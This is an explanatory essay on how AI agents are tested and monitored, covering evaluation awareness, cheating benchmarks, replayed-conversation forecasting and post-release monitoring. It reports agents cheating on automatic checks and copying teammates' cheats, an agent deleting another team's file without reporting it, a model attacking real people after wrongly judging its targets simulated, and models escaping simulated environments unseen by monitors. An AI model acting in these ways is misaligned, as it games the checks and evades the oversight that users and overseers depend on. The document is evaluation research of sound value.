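METR measures how well models handle long tasks by their *time horizon*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50 percent time horizon of about an hour, meaning it completed about half of the tasks that would take a person that long (*Two red-team critiques of METR's research on long tasks*). If its chance of failing were the same in every hour of work, it would complete only about 6 percent of four-hour tasks. The true figure could be higher if the model corrects its mistakes, or lower if they build up, as Prospect Eleven's list of obstacles did.

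Some behaviour may appear only after long use. Anthropic reviewed Claude Mythos Preview's behaviour for 24 hours before letting its staff widely use agents based on the model. The most worrying behaviour emerged only later, during monitored use inside the company, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. The company had been concerned about long tasks on networked computers, which it could hardly reproduce in a day.

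Agents may also behave differently in groups. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six models. The agents could cheat on a task to pass an automatic check and see a shared record of their teammates' work. When the record was empty, 33 percent cheated, compared with 94 percent after seeing a teammate's cheat that had been accepted.

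Even after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat, 34 percent of agents cheated. Cheating also carried over to new tasks. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32 percent of those that had seen only an empty record. Testing one agent at a time would not reveal most of this, much as DARPA's tests with human traffic did not reveal the problems that arose when Talos met Skynet.

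### Models that recognise a test

*Evaluation awareness* is an AI model's recognition that it is probably being tested. This recognition may appear in the model's written reasoning, or researchers may detect it only in the model's internal activity.

The UK government's AI Security Institute tested a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and reported the results in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In 96 percent of runs, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading that reasoning.

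The 96 percent figure doesn't mean that Mythos 5.2 was certain it was in a test, or that it behaved differently as a result. It also doesn't show how often the model suspects a test in ordinary use. If it did so 90 percent of the time, its good behaviour under suspicion would apply to most real use, but at 1 percent, the test would have examined the model in a state that users rarely encounter.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5 models showed far more evaluation awareness in traditional tests than in real conversations.

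Percentages from different tests are hard to compare. Forkast reports that Apollo Research found references to being in an alignment test in 16 percent of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 43 percent for a version of GPT-5.5. The drop could mean that the model detected fewer tests or that it wrote about fewer of the ones it detected.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes the effect of adding one line to a task that tempted models to cheat. The line said that the task was part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 to 53 percent. Peralice called the result very tentative because the experiment took a couple of days and covered a single task.

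In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models responded to warnings and restrictions during long tasks, in tests and in real use. All six did worse in the tests than in real use. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it the correct purpose of the test improved its results substantially, and telling it a wrong purpose made them substantially worse.

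The two findings are consistent if a test's apparent purpose changes a model's behaviour, because peralice's line revealed that the test measured conduct. A model that thinks its ability is being tested might ignore a warning to finish the task, while one that thinks its conduct is being judged might stop. A test can therefore make a model look better or worse than it is in use. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reported the more worrying case, in which a model's covert misconduct increased when researchers removed its awareness of being tested.

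A model can also mistake the real world for a test. In July 2026, during an AISI cybersecurity test, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside the exercise by tampering with software. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model frequently concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

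Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misconduct in a test as important evidence even if the model seems to think that nothing in the test is real. Good behaviour is weaker evidence if the model has recognised the test, since it may have behaved well only for that reason.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had installed software in about 482,000 diesel cars to detect official emissions tests. The software used the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. It turned the emission controls fully on during a test but made them less effective on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

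The laboratory readings were accurate, but the engine rarely ran that way on the road. Repeating the test would have produced more good readings. Researchers at West Virginia University found the excess emissions by driving cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board.

Volkswagen's engineers wrote the rule that made the cars behave differently during emissions tests, so investigators could look for it in the code. Training may cause an AI model to behave differently during tests without anyone intending it, and then there is no written rule to find. But AI models can also be measured in ordinary use, which is what worked for the cars.

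### What a ranking of cheating rates supports

In December 2026, the security start-up Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, and each model's rate is its average over 25 scenarios. Of the 20 models with results, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8 percent, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 62.8 percent.

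*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test of cheating by AI agents. The scenarios cover 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one case, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using and did not report the deletion.

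The gap between 0.8 and 62.8 percent is too wide to be luck, so Gray Swan has good evidence that the two models differ in these scenarios. GPT-6.2 Sol, at 1.1 percent, is too close to Astra for their order to mean much. The average also doesn't show where a model cheats. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would have a rate of 4 percent, and so would one that cheated 4 percent of the time in each. The first would be a bad choice for anyone whose work resembled the scenario it cheated in.

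The evidence is weaker for tasks outside the 25 scenarios. Gray Swan's researchers wrote the scenarios, so they are not a random sample of similar tasks. Even if they were, a model that never cheated in them could still cheat in up to 11 percent of similar tasks.

Two sets of tests give different answers about whether one of two Claude models is more honest than the other. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 tied at 4.1 percent in Gray Swan's test, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. In a benchmark that peralice's group was developing, Fable cheated about 10 percent of the time and Opus about 30 percent. Fable also cheated on an ordinary programming task with flaws in its scoring.

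Counting methods can also affect the measured rates of cheating. AISI uses an AI model to search its own test logs for cheating, and treats the result as a lower bound because the search can miss cases.

*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) makes a broader claim in its headline, that small cheats are a sign of trouble where more is at stake. Some support comes from research that Anthropic published in August 2026, mentioned by InternetUA, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misconduct. A high cheating rate is therefore a reasonable warning, but nobody has shown that Gray Swan's rates predict how often serious incidents occur in use.

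Cheating is also only part of what goes wrong for users. Reward Hacking in the Wild's collection of 3,607 public complaints about AI agents, *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, labels 6 percent as reward hacking, the technical term for this kind of cheating. It labels 17 percent as destructive actions and 43 percent as overeagerness. The shares are rough because the complaints are unverified and come from people who chose to post them. Some of the overeager behaviour would probably count as cheating under Gray Swan's wider definition.

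### Hidden tests and replayed conversations

Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. This also makes it harder for developers to train for the test, just as keeping the Grand Challenge route secret stopped teams from practising on it. Privacy does less to prevent evaluation awareness, in which a model recognises that it is being tested, because a model can tell that a situation is artificial even if it has never seen it before.

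A more realistic test replays real conversations. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI took conversations people had with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. Another AI model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models, and compared their forecasts with what happened after each release.

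The table compares the replay method with two alternatives. One used difficult prompts that had caused trouble before, and the other assumed that each kind of misbehaviour would be as common as it was with the previous model.

| Forecast | Replay did better or was right | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of change, 13 large changes | 12 right | Difficult prompts: 7 right |
| GPT-5.4 rates, 9 kinds of forbidden content | Closer for 6 | Difficult prompts |
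| GPT-5.4 rates, all 20 kinds of misbehaviour | Closer for 11 | Assuming no change |
| GPT-5.4 rates, 11 kinds that changed a lot | Closer for 8 | Assuming no change |

Forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others, and almost any sensible forecast would get that broad order right, so comparing this figure with the 0.39 correlation between gates and places in the 2005 race makes the forecasts look better than they were. Assuming that rates would not change did about as well overall. Replay was most useful when a new model differed a lot from the old one, which is when a developer most needs a warning.

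The largest prediction error was for a kind of cheating called calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the replay and the real system, such as software tools that respond differently. They estimate that removing those differences would reduce the largest error to a factor of about 2.5.

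Evaluation awareness in the replays was close to its level in real use, a considerable advantage over ordinary tests. But the main study covered single replies in ChatGPT and left out business customers and programming agents. Old conversations also can't include uses that become possible only with a new model. And the researchers aimed to detect only new kinds of misbehaviour that occurred at least about three times in 100,000, so the method can miss rare disasters.

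Outside researchers can use a weaker version that replays public chats. When Williams and colleagues tried this on one collection, their forecasts were less accurate but still informative.

### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also study a model's internal activity, which may reveal a suspicion of being tested that the model never writes down. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had an investigator with tools for this review transcripts of the model's behaviour tests. A judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10 for whether awareness of being tested had influenced a choice.

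*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 percent of the transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5. This is a narrower measure than AISI's 96 percent, which counted every run in which the model considered the possibility that it was being tested. cheema criticised Anthropic for not reporting whether the awareness made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers know that many of the results are affected but can't correct for it.

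Studying a model's internal activity can also help explain misconduct. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to reach a user's goal, and that its internal activity indicated awareness that the actions broke the rules. This makes misunderstanding a less likely explanation, so clearer instructions alone might not stop the behavior.

### Monitoring after release

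Monitoring AI systems in use avoids the problem of carrying test results over, because it observes them under real conditions. It has worked reasonably well so far. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 25 cases in which an agent both overstepped its limits and deceived someone. In five cases, the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. But no agent had effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught every case if someone had applied it.

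This may become harder. AISI had models try to escape simulated closed environments while a monitoring program checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest environment, 45 percent of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models, 凤凰网 reports. The model refused to try in 64 percent of runs, so about 16 percent of all runs ended in an undetected escape. AISI tested a pre-release version without safeguards. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

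Reading a model's written reasoning is less useful if the model can also reason without writing it down. GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, up from a previous best of about six minutes. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in AISI's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many of the properties that let people monitor models are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

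A developer also has to search the right records. Anthropic's first search for break-ins covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the four incidents. The fourth, from January 2026, was in a set that the company had not realised was connected to the internet. Anthropic discovered it in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR.
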